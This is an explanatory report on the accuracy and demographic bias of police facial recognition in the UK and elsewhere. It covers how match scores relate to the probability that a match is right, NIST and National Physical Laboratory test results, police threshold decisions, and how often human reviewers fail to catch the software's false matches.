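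We can also write the rule in terms of odds. A match multiplies the odds that the candidate is the right person by h/f, which is 9 in this example. If half the people sought are in the database, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a match raises them to 9 to 1. If only a tenth are, the odds start at 1 to 9 and a match raises them to 1 to 1. The match is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the final odds are lower when the person was less likely to be in the database.

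A search without a threshold always returns a candidate, so f is 100%. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police software, such searches put the right face first 99.9% of the time when the person was in the database. But if only one in ten of the people sought is in the database, about 100 of 1,000 searches will put the right person first and the other 900 will put a stranger first, so the top candidate will be right about 10% of the time.

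A laboratory can measure h and f before a police force buys the software, but it can't measure s, which depends on the force's cases. The share is probably high when police are looking for a local shoplifter they have arrested several times, and low when they are looking for a tourist. A force could estimate it by following up its past searches and recording who turned out to be responsible.

### Why a 93% match is not 93% likely to be right

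Some products display the similarity score as a percentage, which makes it look like a probability. For example, Robert Dillon was wrongfully arrested in Florida after software scored a match at 93%.

The National Physical Laboratory's results show that a candidate's score can be far from the probability that the match is correct. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed 16 correct candidates per 1,000 searches for people in the database, and 25 wrong ones per 1,000 searches for people who were not. If half the people sought are in the database, a candidate who scores between 0.80 and 0.85 therefore has a 16 in 41 chance of being the right person, or about 39%. If only a tenth are, the chance is about 7%. An officer who read a score of 0.82 as "82% likely" would greatly overestimate the probability in both cases.

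Scores above 0.90, by contrast, went to 919 of every 1,000 people who were in the database and to almost nobody else, so a candidate with such a score was almost certainly the right person. The score is therefore useful evidence, but its meaning depends on the product, the kind of picture and the people being searched for.

Averages also hide this difference. At a threshold of 0.80, when half the people sought are in the database, 97% of candidates are correct matches. A police force could truthfully quote that figure in court about a candidate who barely cleared the threshold and was more likely to be wrong than right.

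### Why larger databases produce more false matches

Each additional picture in a database gives the software another chance to find a stranger who looks like the person sought. If q is the probability that it wrongly matches two pictures of different people, and the database holds N pictures, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each comparison with a picture of someone else has a probability q of producing a false match, a search of N such pictures has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^N of producing at least one. When N × q is small, this is roughly N × q, so doubling the size of the database roughly doubles the chance of a false match. If q is one in a million, a search of 10,000 pictures has a 1% chance of producing a false match, and a search of a million has a 63% chance. A search of 19 million, about the number of custody images in the Police National Database,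 would produce 19 false matches on average. The formula treats errors as independent, which is only roughly true, because some faces resemble many others.

A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for the one-to-one checks that phones and passport gates perform. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NIST used this setting to test whether algorithms could tell if two mugshots showed the same person. The best algorithm in March 2026 missed only about one true match in 500. The same threshold would be unsuitable for searching millions of faces, because each search would be likely to return false matches.

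Developers deal with this by raising the threshold as the database grows. In NIST's test on 1.6 million mugshots, the threshold limited false matches to 0.3% of searches, which implies about one false match per 530 million comparisons. At that rate per comparison, about 3.5% of searches in a database of 19 million would produce a false match, and a search of all 1.2 billion images that reportedly feed ICE's Mobile Fortify would produce more than two on average. ICE could set a stricter threshold to avoid this, but the app would then miss more people who are in the database.

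### What the Metropolitan Police's results show

London's Metropolitan Police has the best evidence that police can use facial recognition with very few errors. Its live cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, according to POST. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and that nobody was arrested because of a false alert. Officers spoke to six of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes, and did not stop the other four.

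The force reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is its ten errors as a share of all the faces scanned. This correctly gives a passer-by's risk of a false alert, about one in 300,000. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the errors as a share of alerts, which is about 0.5%, or one in 200.

Even 0.5% is a very good result. The Metropolitan Police later reported a similar one for the calendar year 2025, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces. The South East Londoner, a local news site, calculated from the force's records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 percentage could come from as few as eight alerts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

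Other live deployments have had equally low error rates per face but much more varied error rates per alert:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as a share of faces | Wrong, as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Essex Police, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
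| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which calls the faces "match attempts". The Australian figures come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a summary of a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. The railway figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology.

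British Transport Police had the same error rate per face as the Metropolitan Police, but its only alert was wrong. One alert is far too few to judge the software on, but it does show that a low error rate per face cannot guarantee reliable alerts, because reliability also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. The trial's watchlist covered only serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, and the force said it had deliberately set a high threshold (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by late September the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

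The cameras in Croydon scanned a crowd of similar size. They also raised one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police, but the operation led to 173 arrests. The same effect helps explain the Australian result. Western Australia's error rate was about twice London's per face but six times London's per alert, because it found someone on its watchlist once in about 4,900 faces, compared with once in about 1,500 in London.

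The London figures are limited because they depend on how officers decide that an alert is true. Officers never stopped four of the ten people falsely flagged, so somebody must have classified those alerts without questioning the person. Some of the true alerts may have been classified the same way. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* separates "confirmed" from "unconfirmed" true alerts. On 12 December 2025, for example, it recorded 13 confirmed and two unconfirmed. If a force counts unconfirmed alerts as true, its accuracy figure depends partly on the officers' own judgement of the pictures.

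Second, the figures leave out the people the cameras missed. A system can produce very few false alerts by flagging only the clearest matches. Third, a true alert means only that the software recognised the right person. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, and Big Brother Watch pointed out to the BBC that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying court-imposed conditions.

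The result is still impressive. Police stopped very few people by mistake and caught hundreds of people they were looking for, including some wanted for rape. These figures are evidence against the claim that facial recognition is too inaccurate for any police use.

### Why the results do not carry over to CCTV stills

A detective who searches a national database with a still from a shop's security camera is using the technology very differently, most obviously because the database is much larger. Greater Manchester's watchlists for city-centre operations held about 9,000 people, while the Police National Database holds about 19 million images. If we assume a watchlist of 10,000 in London, the Metropolitan Police's error rate implies about one false match in three billion comparisons. At that rate, about one in 160 searches of the national database would return a false match, so size alone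 would not make the results unreliable.

The bigger problem is that a detective has to use whatever the shop's camera recorded, which may be a few blurred pixels of a face seen from above. Police running a live operation can put the camera where the light is good and people walk towards it. A poor picture lowers the right person's score, so a search at the strict threshold that keeps London's error rate low would often return nothing. The detective can lower or remove the threshold to get a candidate list, but the list will then include far more strangers.

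A retrospective search has the advantage of a higher s than live scanning, because the person in a CCTV still from a burglary is much more likely to be in a custody database than a random passer-by is to be on a watchlist. But a wrong match is harder to clear up. In London a mistaken live alert took less than five minutes to clear up, whereas someone wrongly matched in a retrospective search may first hear of it when police arrive to arrest them.

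### What NIST's tests measure

NIST runs the main independent tests of facial recognition. It tests the algorithms developers submit on large private collections of photographs, which makes it hard for developers to tune their software to the test. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in the search of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm in 2025 missed about one in 2,000 people who were in the database, with a false positive rate of one in 300. The miss rate had fallen to a fifth of its 2020 level. At those rates, the formula gives a 97% chance that a match is right when one in ten of the people sought is in the database, and an 87% chance when one in fifty is.

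*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the gaps between the top vendors had narrowed, and that they were competing on matters such as profile views and performance in the field. The following month TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). In October NIST began requiring new entrants to its search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

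These results mostly concern good photographs. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes its main collection as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" live photos of 12.3 million people, and it also uses three smaller sets of less controlled pictures. Few security cameras record images with the even lighting, plain background and front-facing pose of a mugshot.

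Accuracy falls even when conditions change modestly. When NIST used pictures from a self-service kiosk to search a database of visa photographs, the leading mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30. The Federation compares this with a miss rate of one in 500 for mugshots, which is worse than the 2025 result, and calls the increase typical. People at a kiosk stand close to the camera and have no reason to hide, so a hooded suspect in a dark car park should be much harder to recognise.

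It is difficult to say how much harder. POST reports that the error rate of live recognition rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. Crumpler's *How Accurate Are Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) gives a similar figure from a NIST test, in which a leading algorithm's error rate was 0.1% on good mugshots and 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild". Today's algorithms would do better on the same pictures. The Federation estimates that searches with poor images may produce errors "many orders of magnitude" more often than verification in controlled conditions.

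Researchers have no precise error rate for poor pictures because they lack suitable ones to test on. Passport and visa offices have millions of good photographs with reliable names attached. Nobody has a comparable collection of poor ones, because the police are usually still trying to identify the person in a blurred CCTV image. Poor pictures also vary so much that one error rate could not describe them all. An algorithm might work well in low light but fail when a hand covers the mouth.

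Automatic measures of picture quality help only partly. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor quality score did not always predict a matching failure. Modern algorithms can therefore handle some pictures that a quality check would reject, but a force cannot simply use a quality score to separate reliable searches from unreliable ones.

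Some pictures are clearly too poor to support a match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after a facial recognition search that used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation concludes that nobody could have expected a reliable identification from that picture. NIST's results for the same software on mugshots would have been almost irrelevant to that search.

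Good test results may not apply to the software a police force uses. NIST's tests are voluntary, and a force may be running a version several years old. Averages also don't show differences between demographic groups, such as those the National Physical Laboratory found in the UK police software.

### How companies and police describe accuracy

Companies often quote a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, displays a customer's testimonial that the software identified faces "across millions of images with 99.5% accuracy". If that means 0.5% of comparisons are wrong, a single search of a million images would produce about 5,000 false matches. If it means 0.5% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a match, the software is very good. If it means the right person comes first in 99.5% of searches for people who are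 in the database, it doesn't measure how often the software returns a false match for someone who isn't.

Other companies advertise their place in NIST's rankings. The American developer ROC (2025) announced "top marks" in verification, identification and investigation, and the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top results" in NIST's latest benchmark. Such claims can be true but are little help to a police force in judging a particular match. A ranking shows which algorithm made fewer errors but not how many it made, and because the leading algorithms now perform similarly, a high rank may reflect a tiny difference. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) sets the threshold to zero in the investigation category, so a top mark there reflects only how well the software ranks people who are in the database.

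Police forces tend to report errors as a share of whichever total gives the lowest rate. Western Australia's police put their nine wrong alerts at 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". They did not state that the nine were 3.1% of all alerts, but they did publish all the counts needed to calculate it. The force's website correctly describes the similarity score as a measure of how closely two facial patterns match, and states that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

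A perfect record can be misleading when it covers few alerts. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists an incorrect alert rate of 0 for three operations at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. The cameras there scanned 3,571 faces and raised one alert, so the rate is almost no evidence that the system's matches are reliable.

Critics make similar mistakes, but they overstate the number of errors. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, warned that a system with a supposed accuracy of 99.9% would produce a huge volume of false alerts if police used it to scan 100,000 commuters. An error rate of 0.1% per face would produce about 100 false alerts. At the rate Western Australia's police recorded in their trial, there would be fewer than one.

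## Claims that the system is impartial

Even a low average error rate does not show who bears the errors. Supporters of facial recognition often respond to this concern by calling the software impartial. In November 2026 the Home Office described the UK's next national algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". Whether such a claim is true depends on whether it means that the software has no motive to favour anyone, that its error rates are the same for different groups, or that its use burdens those groups equally.

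### Motives, error rates and burdens

Software has no motive and applies the same calculation to every face, whereas an officer's hostility to a group can affect whom they pick out of a crowd. This is an advantage, but all software has it, including software that makes most of its errors on one group.

Equal error rates across groups are a stronger form of impartiality, and a laboratory can test for them. The test has to compare two rates, because software might wrongly match people from two groups equally often and still miss a larger share of the wanted people in one group.

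The claim that burdens are equal is stronger still. It means that innocent people in every group run the same risk of a wrongful stop or investigation. That risk depends on the software, but also on where the police put cameras, whose pictures they store and whom they search for.

Facial recognition software can have the same error rate for two groups and still expose one to a higher risk of false alerts, depending on where the cameras are. Suppose a town has 90,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B, and the software wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000 from either group. If the police put a camera in a district where half the passers-by belong to B, the first 10,000 passers-by will produce five false alerts for each group. That is one for every 18,000 residents in A and one for every 2,000 in B, so the risk per resident is nine times as high in B.

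Two groups can also face the same risk of being wrongly flagged when the software's error rates differ between them. This would happen if the software were nine times as likely to wrongly flag people in B, but they passed the camera only a ninth as often as people in A. A test of the software alone therefore cannot show that police use it fairly.

### From the early studies to current software

*Gender Shades* (2018) did much to raise public concern about unequal error rates. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Police searches match faces, which is a different task from guessing sex, so the study is weak evidence of how those searches perform.

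In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False positives were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. With good photographs, they were generally most common for people from Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

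CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) still quotes the tenfold and hundredfold differences, but most of the algorithms NIST tested then are out of date. Large gaps persist in newer software. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

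That figure compares two extreme groups, so the typical gap is smaller. It also gives no absolute rate. If the software wrongly matched one pair of Eastern European men in ten million, it would wrongly match one pair of the older women in about 28,000. An error rate of one in 28,000 might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching a large database.

### The test of the UK police software

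The best public evidence about software that police use comes from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the search algorithm in the Police National Database, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The photographs included mugshots, selfies, ordinary camera pictures and phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street.

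The laboratory mixed mugshots of the volunteers with about 180,000 filler images, real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. It used the volunteers' pictures for all the searches, 3,513 for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it. The filler images included about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), so that the software had a similar number of chances to make a mistake with each group.

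At a threshold of 0.80, searches for absent white volunteers returned a wrong person 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Splitting the groups by sex shows a more complicated pattern:

| Group | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.70 | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.80 | Right person returned, threshold 0.80 | Right person returned, threshold 0.90 |
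|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At 0.80, most of the errors for Black volunteers came from searches for Black women. The false positive rate was also higher for volunteers aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

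These differences affect how likely a match is to be right. If one in ten of the people sought is in the database, Bayes' rule gives a match at a threshold of 0.80 a 99.6% chance of being right when the police are looking for a white person, but only about 53% when they are looking for a Black woman. An officer who has learned from searches for white suspects that matches are nearly always right would badly overestimate the chance that a match for a Black woman is right.

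Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives in the test for every group. At that threshold, the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers, and the laboratory found these differences statistically significant. Neither threshold gave equal results on both measures, because at 0.80 the software found wanted people in every group about equally often but its false matches were unequal across groups.

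The size of the gap in false positives is uncertain. The rate for white volunteers, 0.04%, has a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the result) of 0.04 percentage points. A standard error as large as the rate suggests that a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches in this group. The test is strong evidence of a gap, but only weak evidence that the gap was a hundredfold rather than, say, thirtyfold.

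The real database also has a very different composition. The arrest figures the laboratory cites include 68 white men for every Black woman. If custody images follow a similar pattern, a search for a white man involves many more comparisons with similar-looking people than a search for a Black woman does. That would narrow the gap, mainly by increasing false matches for white men. The laboratory notes that a database's composition can affect these differences.

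### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office saw the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation based on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

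It reversed the decision the following month. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". According to the documents, the change had reduced bias by race, age and sex but had also significantly reduced operational effectiveness.

The forces had a serious argument against the stricter threshold. A detective investigating a rape may reasonably prefer ten wrong faces and one right one to an empty list, since a trained operator can easily reject a wrong face. The stricter threshold also isn't neutral between groups. In the laboratory's test it missed Black men most often, and the victims of any crimes those men committed would be among the people harmed.

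But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. Out of 1,000 searches, 560 returned something before the change and 140 after it, so 420 more came back empty. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept about 92% of the correct candidates. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and all 140 remaining results were correct, then only about 152 of the people sought were in the database, and the change removed about 12 correct results and more than 400 wrong ones.

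Police pictures are often much worse, so the true loss was probably greater. Still, many candidates evidently do not lead to an identification. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of only 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches of the Police National Database and a database of child abuse images. Scottish police may not have recorded every success, but the 2% rate is far below the share of UK searches that return a face.

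Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that wrong matches also waste police time. The civil liberties group Liberty (2025) objected that police had kept expanding their use of a system they knew was biased. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, elected officials who oversee the forces, concluded in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that police had put the technology into use without adequate safeguards.

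The forces' argument would be stronger if they had shown that operators reject wrong candidates equally well in every group. The laboratory did not test this because its study covered only the software. Police chiefs also had intermediate options, such as keeping the higher threshold for minor offences or warning investigators that a low-scoring match for a Black woman was especially weak evidence.

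The public and some responsible officials learned of the bias late. Ministers first heard of it in October 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published an updated version in December, 21 months after the department saw the draft findings.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias until the week before.

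When it published the results, the Home Office attributed the bias to "a limited set of circumstances". That description could mislead, because the laboratory had looked for thresholds that police might actually use when it chose 0.80 for comparing false positives. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police were using. In the year to March 2026, 74% of retrospective searches returned a possible match, so it seems unlikely that police had restored the stricter setting.

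### Whether the bias harmed anyone

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the bias had affected people. In a report published in November 2026, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate investigative action.

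Those findings show that the software's errors were unequal and that some officers acted on weak results. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't count the people wrongly arrested or questioned, or break down the mishandled cases by ethnicity, so it doesn't show how much harm the bias itself did.

Officials had earlier given two reassurances. The government's *Summary* of the laboratory's test reported that police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. But the inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, which weakens this reassurance. By November 2025, forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. However, an arrest is only the most visible harm, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned because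 of a wrong match.

### The replacement "without bias"

The government has bought a new algorithm from IDEMIA for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a method and a set of pictures similar to those it had used for the old software. The government's *Summary* of that test reports that the algorithm can search very accurately "using settings at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance". A Home Office spokesperson described this in December 2025 as "no statistically significant bias", and eleven months later the department had shortened it to "without bias".

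A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce in a test of that size. A real difference can fail this standard if the test included too few people. In the laboratory's test of the old software, at a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2%, or one in 83, for Black women and zero for white women and men. The laboratory judged these differences too small to be statistically significant, but a Black woman whose picture is in the database would still have reason to care about that rate.

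Even a result of zero false matches leaves some doubt about the true rate. The old test included 60 Black women, who probably account for about 590 of the searches for people not in the database. If none of 590 independent searches produces a false match, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 200. Each woman appeared in several searches, so the searches were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

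The laboratory defines a system as "equitable" if there are no differences between groups, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. "Without bias" suggests that there are no differences at all, but the published summary supports only a lack of significant differences at certain settings.

The settings are the bigger problem with the phrase. At a threshold of 0.90, the old software also produced no false positives for any group, but it found some groups less often than others and, in the forces' experience, a stricter threshold returned too little. The new algorithm is an improvement if it finds wanted people at high and similar rates across groups with a fair setting. The summary indicates that it can do this with the laboratory's pictures, but many police searches use blurred stills that would score lower. Detectives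 may then ask for a lower threshold again, and the government's summary allows the police to consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy".

The Home Office has promised to monitor how accurate and fair the service is in use, which would be a better basis for its claim than a laboratory test. In December 2025 it expected the new algorithm to be operational in 2026, but by November 2026 it was promising that forces could start adopting it in 2027.

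Tests of live systems need the same care. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, a live facial recognition algorithm from the company Corsight, at three thresholds and with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63. It makes no such statement about the lowest threshold, 50. (These thresholds are on Corsight's own scale.)

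The public record of Essex Police, which used Corsight's software, showed only one false alert. The force still paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). One false alert is too few to show whether one group is wrongly flagged more often than another, and a count of false alerts cannot show whether the cameras miss more wanted people in some groups.

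The force that paused treated possible bias as a reason to stop and check. Forces do this less often with stored images. In audits published in August 2026, the ICO found that forces complied with data protection rules better in live use than in retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO told forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

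### Who the police look for, and whose faces they store

Even if an algorithm were impartial, the distribution of its errors would depend on how the police used it. The National Physical Laboratory showed this with the old software by recalculating its results for different mixes of people sought. In the table below, the people sought match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, and none of them is in the database, so every candidate the software returns is wrong. The population shares are approximate and assume equal numbers of women and men in each ethnic group.

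| Group | Share of population | Share of people sought | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 5% | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 5% | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 2% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 2% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 41% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 41% | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The police look for so many white men that white men receive more of the wrong matches than any other group, even though the software is least likely to make a false match when searching for them. Black men fare worst relative to their share of the population. They make up about 2% of it but 16% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although the software's false positive rate is much lower for them than for Black women. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police look for can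 affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

These figures come from a database with equal numbers from all six groups. Real databases add another imbalance, because a retrospective search can wrongly match only people whose pictures the police hold. Black people's share of arrests is more than twice their share of the population. Wilding and Milmo point out in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of those whose pictures the police keep have never been charged. The inspectorate also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them at risk of false matches.

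A watchlist can have a similar effect on people who have never had contact with the police. Suppose a watchlist holds 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. Suppose also that the software wrongly matches two strangers from the same group once in a million comparisons, and strangers from different groups almost never. An innocent passer-by from A then has about an 800 in a million chance of being wrongly matched, and one from B about 200 in a million. The software is equally accurate for both groups in each comparison, but people in A face four times the risk because the watchlist holds four times as many people from their group.

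With mobile searches, officers choose directly whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales Police scanned by phone in 2025, compared with about 7% of the area's population. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. The force acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

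Part of the gap may reflect whom the police had reason to stop. Most of the scans were of people whom officers suspected of a crime, of breaching bail or of being unlawfully at large, and ethnic minorities made up 11% of arrests in the area. They were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned when measured against population, but about two and a half times as likely when measured against arrests. The best baseline would be everyone whom officers stopped and could not identify, and neither population nor arrests measures that. Even so, the disparity arises before the software compares any faces, so a more accurate algorithm would not remove it.

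The placement of cameras raises the same question. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for example, concentrated its system in areas where white people were not the largest group. Police can reasonably reply that cameras belong where crime is high, and that residents of those areas, who are often from minorities themselves, benefit most when officers catch violent offenders. This may justify an unequal burden, but police who argue this way accept that the burden is unequal. A law planned by the government would require police technology to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Such tests can compare error rates, but to find out whether its use of the software is fair, a force would also need to record whom it searches for, where it puts its cameras and whom its officers stop.

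## Whether a human reviewer catches the software's mistakes

The police's main answer to the software's errors and biases is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every match. According to the government's *Summary* of the laboratory's test, these checks have always been in place and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm, and the summary gives no error rate for the people who review its results.

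For the check to protect people, four things must be true:

1. Reviewers can tell strangers' faces apart well enough to reject the software's wrong candidates.
2. They judge the faces independently of what the software reported.
3. They have time to look properly and the authority to reject every candidate.
4. Their employer has tested them and knows how often they are right.

### How well people compare strangers' faces

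The average person makes mistakes in 10% to 30% of standard tests with unfamiliar faces, according to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. People may expect to do better because most are very good at matching faces they know. Doing the task for a living does not necessarily help. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photo ID. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than the general public on a standardised test.

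Checking a candidate list is harder than comparing one pair. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how much harder, using an older version of search software from Cognitec, which supplies the Police National Database. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for faces similar to an applicant's. Participants then saw the applicant's picture above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say there was none. In half of the trials, one candidate was an earlier picture of the applicant, and in the other half all eight were other people.

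| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff, who normally check about 60 such lists a day, scored slightly below the 50% that somebody would have scored by answering "not there" every time. Length of service made no difference, but individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

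The time limit probably wasn't the main problem, since 36 students who took an earlier, untimed version got only 45% right with adult faces. The age of the pictures mattered more. The two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average, and police may have a more recent custody image. But passport photographs are much clearer than most CCTV stills.

### Why the software's mistakes are hard to see

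Ageing can explain why participants missed the right face, but not why they so often picked a stranger when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues think the reason is the search itself. Suppose only one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like a suspect to fool a reviewer. A reviewer who sees eight random strangers will almost never be fooled. But a database of a million people contains about 100 of these lookalikes, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list, so all eight candidates may be lookalikes. In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, the researchers built ten-face line-ups themselves, and participants were wrong only 30% of the time.

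Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on real errors made by four current commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people whom the algorithms had wrongly matched and three genuine matches, without being told what the algorithm had decided. All the photographs were of good quality.

The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. In the loosest group, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. In the strictest group, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. They accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms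 as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

Despite these results, a strict threshold is still much safer than a loose one. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept about 90 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would produce ten, and they would accept two or three. But an agency can't assume that its reviewers will remove the same share of errors at every setting, because the errors that pass a strict threshold are the most convincing.

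In the earlier example, a search campaign produced 90 right candidates and 90 wrong ones. Reviewers who accept 67% of genuine matches and 21% of false ones would confirm about 60 of the right candidates and 19 of the wrong ones. Their review would cut the share of wrong matches from a half to about a quarter, and would also reject about 30 people the police were looking for. The review would be useful, but it would be reckless to arrest everyone the reviewers confirmed.

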